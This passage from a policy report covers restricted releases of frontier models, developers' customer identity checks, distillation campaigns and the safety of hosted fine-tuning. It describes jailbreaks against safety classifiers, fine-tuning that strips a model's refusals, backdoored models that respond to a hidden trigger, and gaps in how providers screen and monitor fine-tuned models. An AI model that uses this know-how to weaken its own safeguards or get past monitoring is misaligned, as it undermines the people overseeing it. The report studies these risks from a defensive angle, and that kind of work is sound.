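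Google followed a similar order with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first gave the model to selected defenders in its Fairwind Program, without the usual cyber guardrails. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of those who should get a head start. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers would get access next, but that Google gave no date for a general launch.

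On 6 October, Anthropic turned its invitation-only project into a standing programme with three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work. It moved the Glasswing members into a level called Specialized Access. The programme also covers newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

### Who decided

| Model | Restricted from | First users | Time until wider access | Who decided on the restriction |
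|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations | No public release planned; Fable 5 followed after 63 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not restricted at launch | Everyone, with risky requests diverted | Offline for 19 days from 12 June | Commerce Department |
| Claude Mythos 5, at launch | 9 June | Glasswing partners | Offline from 12 June | Anthropic, working with the government |
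| Claude Mythos 5, on its return | 26 June | More than 100 US companies and agencies | Export controls lifted after 4 days; still limited to vetted users | Commerce Department, then Anthropic with the government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 partners | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Daybreak Access organisations | 5 days or less | OpenAI |
| Astra's advanced cyber uses | 3 September | A small group of testers | Vetted defenders next; no public access planned at launch | OpenAI |
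| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Defenders in the Fairwind Program | No general date at launch | Google |

By this report's grades, staged release is documented at all three companies. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, two months before the June directive. OpenAI and Google also presented the limits on Astra and Argon as their own decisions, but by then the directive had shown that the government could force a company to restrict a model. It is harder to say whether the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol were voluntary. OpenAI agreed to a request under a voluntary policy, but it published the request's terms two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's models, and it waited for official approval before going further. In that position, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

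### What the restricted stage achieved

Restricting access to a model can give defenders time to repair their software before attackers get similar tools, and give the developer time to improve its safeguards before the public can use the model.

For defenders, the evidence that Anthropic published with Glasswing is impressive but incomplete. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave three examples that the maintainers had already fixed:

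- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem;
- several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, which the model combined to take an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

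Anthropic had found many of these vulnerabilities itself in the weeks before the announcement. They are good evidence of what the model could do, but not of what the partners achieved with it. The number of repairs matters more than the number of discoveries, because attackers can still exploit a known flaw that nobody has fixed. For many of the remaining flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the details to attackers before then.

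Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities the project had fixed. Its stated condition for wider release was that the safeguards should be strong enough. The report was due on 6 July, almost four weeks after the public launch of Fable 5, so wider release did not depend on a public account of the repairs.

Rivals' progress also limited how long defenders had. On 26 June, 80 days after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. This suggests that a developer can give defenders a lead of months at best, and a maintainer has to repair a flaw and get users to install the update within that time. However, one benchmark doesn't establish that the two models were equally dangerous.

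The benefit to Anthropic's own safeguards is easier to see. In the month before it launched Fable 5, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. But Glasswing could not show how well the new classifiers would work in public, because its partners were using the model for security work, which the classifiers are meant to block. The classifiers were tested in public with Fable 5, and Amazon's jailbreak led to improvements within weeks.

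OpenAI designed its preview of GPT-5.6 to test whether the safeguards would get in the way of legitimate work. Approved partners are well suited to this because they can report when the system wrongly blocks or delays them, but they can't show how criminals would attack it. To test for such attacks, OpenAI used human experts and an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which took more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

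### Objections to restricted access

Whoever picks the first users decides which companies can repair their products before attackers catch up. Most of Glasswing's launch partners are among the largest companies in technology or finance. Anthropic argued that the partners' systems account for a very large share of potential targets, so repairs would also protect people who never use the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed that access should be restricted.

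This answer is convincing for operating systems and browsers, which nearly everyone uses, but weaker for a bank, whose repairs mainly protect the bank and its customers. Anthropic suggested that an independent body could eventually take over large security projects of this kind. That body could also choose the participants, so that the decision isn't made by a company that may want to sell to them.

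Since June the US government has had some of the same power. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described his letter as the start of government control over frontier releases. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

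Foreign defenders had the most obvious reason to complain. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the directive ended that access within days. Chatham House argued that shutting out allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence countries would need in a crisis. It also doubted that such restrictions can fully prevent powerful technology from spreading.

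The government replied that hostile actors might get around the safeguards and misuse the models. That concern is reasonable, because each additional organisation with access adds accounts that could be stolen or misused. But nationality is a poor guide to this risk. The June directive barred a security researcher at an allied government's agency but left American citizens free to use the model, whatever their intentions.

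Small organisations are at a disadvantage even inside the United States, because they seldom write widely used software and may have no security team to use a model like Mythos. The executive order partly addresses this by telling agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. Open-source maintainers could also apply to Anthropic for access. OpenAI conceded that Astra's safeguards, which limit what ordinary customers can do, would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work.

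None of these releases came with public criteria precise enough for an outsider to predict when access would widen. Anthropic required safeguards that could "reliably prevent misuse" but gave no figure for reliability. The government's tests for covered models are classified. OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical, which determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, but the definition doesn't specify how many testers must use Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, or for how long, before more defenders get them.

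Some secrecy is defensible, since attackers could use detailed test results to decide which weaknesses to look for. Developers also can't know in advance which problems a new model will have. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The scale could help developers decide more consistently when to withdraw a model. They could also use it to set a rule for widening access, such as requiring that no jailbreak above a certain severity has gone unfixed for a month. Developers could publish such a rule without helping attackers.

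## How do developers check who their customers are?

A developer must know who its users are to limit a model to approved users. Anthropic had to switch Claude Fable 5 off for everyone in June 2026 because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

Banks have dealt with the same problem for decades, because laws against money laundering require them to know their customers. A bank's checks have four steps:

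1. Identify the customer by asking for a name, date of birth and address.
2. Verify those details against an official document or a trusted database.
3. Assess the risk by finding out who owns a company, what the account is for and whether anyone involved is under sanctions.
4. Keep watching the account, and report suspicious transactions to the authorities.

AI developers have copied parts of each step, but do them in a different order. A bank normally finishes the first three steps before the customer can move money. An AI developer usually opens an account for anyone with an email address and, for paid services, a payment card. It then watches how the customer uses the model, and asks for identification only if the customer wants something restricted or does something suspicious.

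In 2023, the experts endorsed screening people before giving them any access to a powerful model. Anthropic did less than this with Fable 5, which was among the most capable models of its time, offering it to the public without asking every user for ID.

Developers' checks reach one of four levels:

| Level | What the developer learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Email address and payment card | Someone can read the emails and pay | Whether the name is real |
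| Verified identity document | A real person holds the document | Whom they work for and what they plan |
| Verified organisation | The organisation exists, and the applicant can act for it | What its staff and customers do with the access |
| Vetted purpose | What the applicant plans, with some evidence | Whether they will keep to the plan |

### OpenAI's checks on API customers

OpenAI began asking API customers for identification in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that the scheme, Verified Organization, gave customers who submitted a government ID access to advanced models and extra capabilities. The scheme relied on one person's ID. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* adds that an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so the same person could still verify about four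 a year.

OpenAI has since tightened the scheme and split it into a business check and an identity check. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, customers may have to pass one or both before they can use certain products, features or models. For the business check, OpenAI can ask for the organisation's legal name, address, registration number and official documents, and for evidence that the applicant can act on its behalf. It may compare the answers with official registers and screen the customer for risk. OpenAI also asks what the organisation does or how it intends to use OpenAI's services.

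OpenAI's identity check requires a person to photograph a physical ID and may also require a selfie. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block anyone who tries to verify more.

A customer who fails a check keeps their existing access but doesn't gain access to the new or sensitive products it protects. Staff can't override a result or give details of the decision.

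Verifying an organisation also reveals little about the people inside it. Litan, an analyst interviewed by IT Brew (2025), pointed out that OpenAI's 2025 scheme did not verify individual users, so a company with 500 programmers could pass with one person's passport.

OpenAI does not routinely ask ChatGPT users for ID. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company occasionally asks people to prove they are eligible to use its services, and makes no exceptions for those it asks. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a programmer complained of being unable to use GPT-5 through the API after failing the check, even though anyone could use GPT-5 in ChatGPT at the time.

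One reason to treat the API more strictly than the app is that customers can use it to send requests automatically and in bulk, which matters for distillation and large-scale fraud. Automation matters less for someone who wants a few dangerous answers and can ask for them in the app.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI checks customers most thoroughly in its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. It launched the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for customers willing to do more to prove that they defend against cyberattacks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Early participants included US Bank and the security company Zscaler. OpenAI also gave government testers in the United States and Britain a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, so they could evaluate its capabilities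 and safeguards.

The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals who apply for Blue need a paid plan, extra account security and a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in. They must also pass an identity check, which includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI rejects anyone whose ID shows they are under 18.

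GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse fewer cybersecurity requests from customers with Blue access. GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red access. Organisations with Red access can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber. They need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber and must connect from internet addresses on an approved list. People without Daybreak access can use ChatGPT with the normal restrictions on cybersecurity.

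Organisations apply through a separate process. OpenAI asks them who they are, what their professional use case is and how they plan to benefit from the programme. They must also agree to legal terms and attest to their answers. This is a vetted purpose, the highest of the four levels. OpenAI can check that a security company exists and does security work, but it can't know what an employee will later ask the model, so it keeps some safeguards in place after approval. Customers may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI can still block a request that looks like an attack.

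The checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the affected individuals and told them to apply again. It apologised, but didn't say in its notice whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the checks.

There is less evidence of customer checks in biology. In its August 2025 safety documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI announced a programme to give vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of the model. Anthropic planned a similar programme for Fable 5. These announcements count as stated, while the cybersecurity programme counts as documented. A customer's purpose may also be harder to vet in biology. A security company can show that it owns the systems it wants to test, but a laboratory has to convince an AI company that its research is legitimate and its premises are secure.

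### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in 2026. It uses a verification company, Persona Identities, and users need a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users might have to do this when they want to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures.

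Anthropic announced a new privacy policy, effective from 8 July, that covered ID scans, selfies and measurements of users' faces. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesperson, said this applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The check would let them appeal instead of losing their accounts outright.

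Anthropic most likely reserved a broad right to ask for ID and at first used it mainly on flagged accounts. Its list would then cover everyone it may ask, while Aciman was describing the people it was asking in June. Routine integrity checks could also be how accounts get flagged. But a user can want a restricted capability without having done anything suspicious, so Aciman's description doesn't cover every case on the list. Anthropic did not say how many users it was asking.

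Anthropic explains how users can retry a failed check but doesn't say what they lose if they refuse one. It may still ban a verified user for breaking its rules, being under 18 or having created the account in an unsupported country.

For its most capable cybersecurity models, Anthropic also vets customers' purposes, first through Project Glasswing and since October through the programme that replaced it.

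### Other developers

Much less information is public about other companies. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected defenders through its Fairwind Program, so it has vetted some customers' purposes. For ordinary business customers, IT Brew describes administrator controls at Google and access permissions at Microsoft. These help a customer decide which of its employees can use a model, but they don't help Google or Microsoft judge whether the customer is trustworthy.

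Microsoft vets some customers. Those who use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service have had to apply for permission if they wanted to weaken the content filters or switch off human review for abuse. Amazon has asked first-time users of Anthropic's models on its cloud service to describe their use case, though that doesn't mean it checks their answers.

Since January 2023, China has required companies that offer AI-generated content services to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or ID number. The checks are meant to make people traceable when they publish content, and a company cannot tell from a phone number whether someone plans to misuse a model.

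| Developer | Identity or organisation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Documented for some products and users | Documented for cybersecurity, stated for biology |
| Anthropic | Documented for some users | Documented for cybersecurity, stated for biology |
| Google | No public evidence | Documented for cybersecurity |
| Microsoft | No public evidence | Documented for customers who want fewer safeguards |
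| Amazon | No public evidence | No public evidence beyond a form |
| Meta and xAI | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Chinese developers | Required by law for users in China; no public evidence for customers abroad | No public evidence |

### Distillation as a test of the checks

The best public evidence on how well these checks work comes from distillation, which here means copying a rival's model through its outputs. This takes a very large number of answers, so the people doing it often need many accounts.

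In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so none of the three should have been a customer.

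In a letter to US senators in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, according to ThePrint, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

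OpenAI reported its own case on 30 September. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), someone had been extracting the models' reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but published no technical evidence for this.

| Developer affected | Accused company | Accounts | Volume | Period |
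|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, disclosed in February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million exchanges | Not given |
| Anthropic, disclosed in June | Alibaba | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million exchanges | 22 April to 5 June |
| Anthropic, disclosed in September | Alibaba | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July |
| OpenAI, disclosed in September | Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | 15,000 | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July; no total given | Early July to 28 July |

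The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. Even if the later count includes all 28.8 million exchanges from the earlier one, it adds at least 122 million. Either most of the activity came after 5 June, or Anthropic's first count missed a lot of it.

It is hard to tell how quickly OpenAI noticed the campaign. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July and stopped the campaign on 28 July, about four weeks later. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI spotted low-level activity on 1 July, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* refers only to the "earliest observed activity", which the company may have found later in its records. The campaign grew from 4,000 suspicious users on 24 and 25 July to 15,000 by 28 July.

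Anthropic did not say how long it took to detect the three campaigns it disclosed in February. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could see MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

Simple limits on each account would not have stopped the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic disclosed in June. Spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, the 28.8 million exchanges would come to about 26 per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach. At the peak that Anthropic reported in September, just over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, which is much easier to notice.

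These cases show that people could open thousands of fraudulent accounts. They provide less evidence about checks of identity documents, because neither company disclosed how many of the accounts had passed one. Anthropic wrote that the people behind the campaigns most often exploited education accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. It has since strengthened verification for all three. OpenAI improved its sign-up controls after the July campaign, which suggests it also saw account creation as a weak point.

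An ID check would make such campaigns more expensive. If each person could verify only one account, 25,000 accounts would require 25,000 people's documents. But a well-funded company might pay for them, and it needs far fewer accounts if each can send hundreds of requests a day. Many experts in the 2024 survey doubted that KYC would stop states, and these campaigns suggest that large companies could be nearly as hard to stop.

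Developers also have a commercial reason to check customers, since distillation helps their rivals. Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem too, because the copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Google and OpenAI had made similar complaints by February, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 requests.

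The US government supports the companies' account. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six Chinese companies and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, even though Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a safeguard against distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce said the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

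### Resold access and stolen credentials

A developer may know who its customer is without knowing who is using the model. Many of the accounts in the distillation campaigns belonged to proxy services, which resell access to people who can't or don't want to buy it directly. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

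Banks have a similar problem with companies that hide their real owners, and regulators require banks to identify those owners. AI developers have less information to work with. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned that requests also arrive through cloud companies and through services that combine many developers' models and strip out information about the user. They therefore recommended that developers, cloud companies and these services share information about suspicious activity. They also advised developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. But eSecurity Planet points out that large businesses can produce some of the same patterns legitimately, so high volume alone doesn't prove misuse.

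A business that looks honest can also pass on other people's requests. ThePrint reported that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their own customers' live conversations to Claude and using its answers as training data. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information, and the customers probably did not know that their messages were going to another company.

Identity checks don't stop someone who uses stolen credentials, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an account. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

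OpenAI's newer requirements for Daybreak address the risk of stolen credentials. If an individual's account requires a physical security key, a thief can't log in with the password alone. The list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber should make a stolen API key useless from any other address.

Only one of the cases Anthropic described from December 2025 to August 2026 involved misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a distillation case. This is encouraging, but customer checks may not be the reason. Few people had access to the Mythos models, the public could use Fable only for the last part of that period, and Fable's safety classifiers diverted most risky requests. Anthropic's report also covers only a selection of the cases it detected.

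### Privacy, breaches and exclusion

Identity checks connect a person's legal name and face to an account that may contain very private conversations about their health, relationships or legal problems. Some people would be less open with a chatbot if they had to show a passport first. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reported concerns about collecting biometric data.

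Anthropic has tried to limit how much data it collects. Persona holds the IDs and selfies and must delete them within limits that Anthropic sets. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems or train its models on them. SC Media reports that users have still criticised Persona's data retention and its links to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both companies.

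Using an outside company means fewer copies of each document, but it puts documents from many businesses' customers in one place, which makes that company an attractive target for hackers. People whose photos are stolen can't change their faces as they could a password. Discord, a chat platform, disclosed in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' IDs through a contractor. Users had submitted many of the photos to appeal decisions about their age.

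Some legitimate customers can't pass the checks. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people, many of them children, have no official proof of identity. OpenAI and Anthropic also reject digital IDs and temporary paper documents, even when a government issued them. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI may block accounts that use its API from a country it doesn't support.

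Living in a supported country may not be enough either. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) covers complaints from Russian passport holders in countries such as New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia, who lost access to Claude after submitting their IDs. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic's published rules don't ban Russian citizens, and nobody has established that these users lost access because of their nationality. One user received a message that gave signs of rule-breaking on the account as the reason. On OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company in *Organization Verification Policy* to clarify whether it accepts Russian IDs.

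Mistakes can be hard to correct. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, another forum post, an applicant reported that OpenAI's system had locked the check because of a problem with the language of their documents. A reply said that support staff could not reset it or allow a second attempt. OpenAI now allows retries in some cases, and Anthropic lets users try several times and then contact its staff. These complaints don't show how often the checks reject legitimate customers, but they do show that a student whose only ID is unacceptable, and who has no other way to get access, is likely to lose out more than a company running a distillation campaign, which can try thousands of accounts.

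### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Some proposals would require cloud companies that rent out computer chips, as well as AI developers, to carry out KYC checks. A customer who rents enough chips can train a model, or run one whose weights they already have, without an AI developer monitoring them. The cloud company may not be able to see what the customer is computing, but it knows how many chips they are using and for how long. Very large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so the company could concentrate its checks on relatively few customers.

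In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers, including those who bought through foreign resellers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from President Trump's executive order of January 2021, and the reporting requirement came from President Biden's order of October 2023.

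When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, ending the instruction to collect reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained in place, so the department could still have required the identity checks, but it had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

Such a rule would not have prevented the distillation campaigns, because the people behind them sent requests to Claude and ChatGPT, which ran on computers the developers had arranged. It could have revealed a later step if a foreign company rented American chips to train a model on the answers. A company that owned its chips or rented them from a cloud provider the rule didn't cover would have avoided the check.

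## What checks apply when a customer fine-tunes a model?

Identity checks establish who a customer is, but a customer who fine-tunes a model also changes how it behaves. The refusals that a developer trains into a model depend on the model's weights, so the developer can't lock them as a separate part. Fine-tuning changes those weights, or adds new ones, to make the model better at the customer's task. This can weaken the refusals unless the training is designed to preserve them, so a customer can weaken them by accident as well as on purpose.

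### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that even common, harmless datasets made models of that time less safe, though less so than data chosen to do harm. One experiment on OpenAI's service cost 20 cents, according to a policy brief on this work from Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's AI institute. The altered model helped with many kinds of harmful request that the researchers had never trained it on. They concluded that fine-tuning had broadly removed the model's safeguards rather than taught it new harmful behaviour.

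More recent studies still find that fine-tuning can make a model less safe. *HyperSafe* (2026), which proposes a way to repair fine-tuned models, cites earlier work in which the share of harmful answers on standard tests rose from under 5% to over 40% after training on entirely harmless data. That increase is an example of how severe the damage can be, rather than an estimate of the usual effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Their safety scores varied, often substantially, with the data, the settings and even the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. Two customers who train the same model on the same data can therefore get models that differ in safety.

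Outside researchers can't easily repeat these experiments on the strongest closed models of 2026, because developers rarely let anyone fine-tune them. Newer models may resist the damage better, but there is little public evidence either way.

### What a fine-tuning service can check

Most hosted services offer supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests and the answers they want, and the model learns to imitate those answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The fine-tuned model then runs on the provider's servers. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending such services, argues that this makes the provider entirely responsible for safety.

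The provider can first decide who may fine-tune a model by checking customers' identities and asking why they need an altered model, but it can't know what data they will upload later. Vetting also does little to prevent accidental damage, since an honest company can weaken a model's refusals without noticing.

Next, the provider can screen the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. The training job fails if the check finds content above a set severity. This should stop openly harmful data, but *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's dataset may look completely innocuous. *Surgery* assumes that a provider can't separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

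Reinforcement fine-tuning is probably harder to screen, because much of what the model learns depends on the grader. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, customers can write graders in their own code. A provider that checked only the tasks would not know which answers the grader scores highly.

After training, the provider can test the model, which may reveal damage that nobody could have predicted from the data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of test, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and checks them for the same four harms it looks for in the training data. Neither list has a separate category for cyberattacks or biological weapons, the dangers that worried developers most in 2026, although OpenAI's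 category for illegal acts could cover some of them.

A dangerous model can also pass these tests. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* describes models that seem harmless until a user supplies a trigger known only to the attacker. Chance affects safety scores too, and can decide whether a model close to the threshold passes or fails.

The tests can also reject harmless models. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a version of GPT-4.1 mini trained on plans for analysing data had failed, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, so the fault was probably in OpenAI's checks.

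OpenAI and Microsoft tell customers which categories a model failed. Honest customers need this information to correct their data, but it could also help dishonest ones. Providers therefore have reason to investigate repeated failures. Microsoft records only whether a model may be deployed and doesn't store training data as part of the evaluation, which protects customers' privacy but leaves less evidence for an investigation.

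A provider could try to repair an unsafe model instead of rejecting it. Some methods add safety examples or constraints during training, while others alter the weights afterwards, which can damage the skill the customer paid for. HyperSafe is meant to restore the original model's refusals without changing the weights. A service with many customers would also need a repair that takes few resources to apply to each new model.

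Once the customer starts using the model, the provider can run safety classifiers on requests and answers. Fine-tuning doesn't change these classifiers, so they can still block a dangerous answer from a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. However, they may miss harm that isn't obvious from the text. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* mentions safety classifiers and cybersecurity checks among the company's own safeguards for its API, but describes none designed for fine-tuned models.

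Claude Fable 5 depends more than GPT-6 Astra on classifiers outside the model, which would keep working after fine-tuning. For Astra, OpenAI relied largely on the model's refusals, which fine-tuning could weaken. Offering Astra for fine-tuning would therefore be riskier than offering Fable 5, unless OpenAI first added stronger classifiers.

Monitoring can reveal patterns that a classifier misses when it judges one exchange at a time. This monitoring may be easier for a fine-tuned model if the provider knows what the model is for. For example, questions about viruses would be out of place for a model fine-tuned to sort invoices.

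Finally, the provider can withdraw the model. Microsoft does not let customers download models they fine-tune on its serverless service, where Microsoft manages the computers, so a customer can't keep a copy after losing access. But withdrawal can't undo harm from answers the model has already given.

### Who can fine-tune which models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly limited hosted fine-tuning to their older or smaller models. The evidence for Anthropic and Google dates from June 2026.

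| Developer of the model | Models customers can fine-tune | Service | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | Microsoft | Generally available |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, by reinforcement fine-tuning | Microsoft | Invited customers |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud customers |
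| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google Cloud | Google's cloud customers |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 and Ministral 3B | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in steps. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini along with their fine-tuned versions. According to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini were due to shut down on 23 October.

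OpenAI gave a commercial reason for shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes a company email telling developers that its newer models follow instructions better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we’re seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention safety. Sawers also reports that OpenAI will not add newer models to the service while winding it down.

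Some people in the industry found this explanation plausible. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss, of the software company Arize, thought most developers had lost interest, while a few companies with specialist teams were training models more than ever.

Meanwhile, Microsoft was expanding its own service for fine-tuning OpenAI's models. In February it extended GPT-4o training for existing customers, as its employee davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. In April it made o4-mini training available from at least 13 of its cloud regions, and in May it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 out of preview for selected customers. This expansion fits OpenAI's commercial explanation, because it would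 be odd for such a close partner to expand hosted fine-tuning of OpenAI's models if OpenAI thought it was too dangerous. However, Microsoft may have made these decisions on its own.

In November, Microsoft also released a public preview of Programmed Training, in which customers write the training procedure and Microsoft runs the chips, as Brady (2026) explains in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*. Giving customers this much control may make it harder for a provider to tell what they are teaching a model.

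Customers who want to train a stronger model can also use services that fine-tune open-weight models. Microsoft offers several of these models, including Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Together AI advertises a service called *Together Post-Training*, which trains Qwen, GLM and Kimi models that customers then own. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched a similar service called Tinker in October 2025. Tinker had a waitlist until that December. Its customers can download the weights they have trained, so the company cannot withdraw those models later.

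### How the AI Safety Index describes the companies

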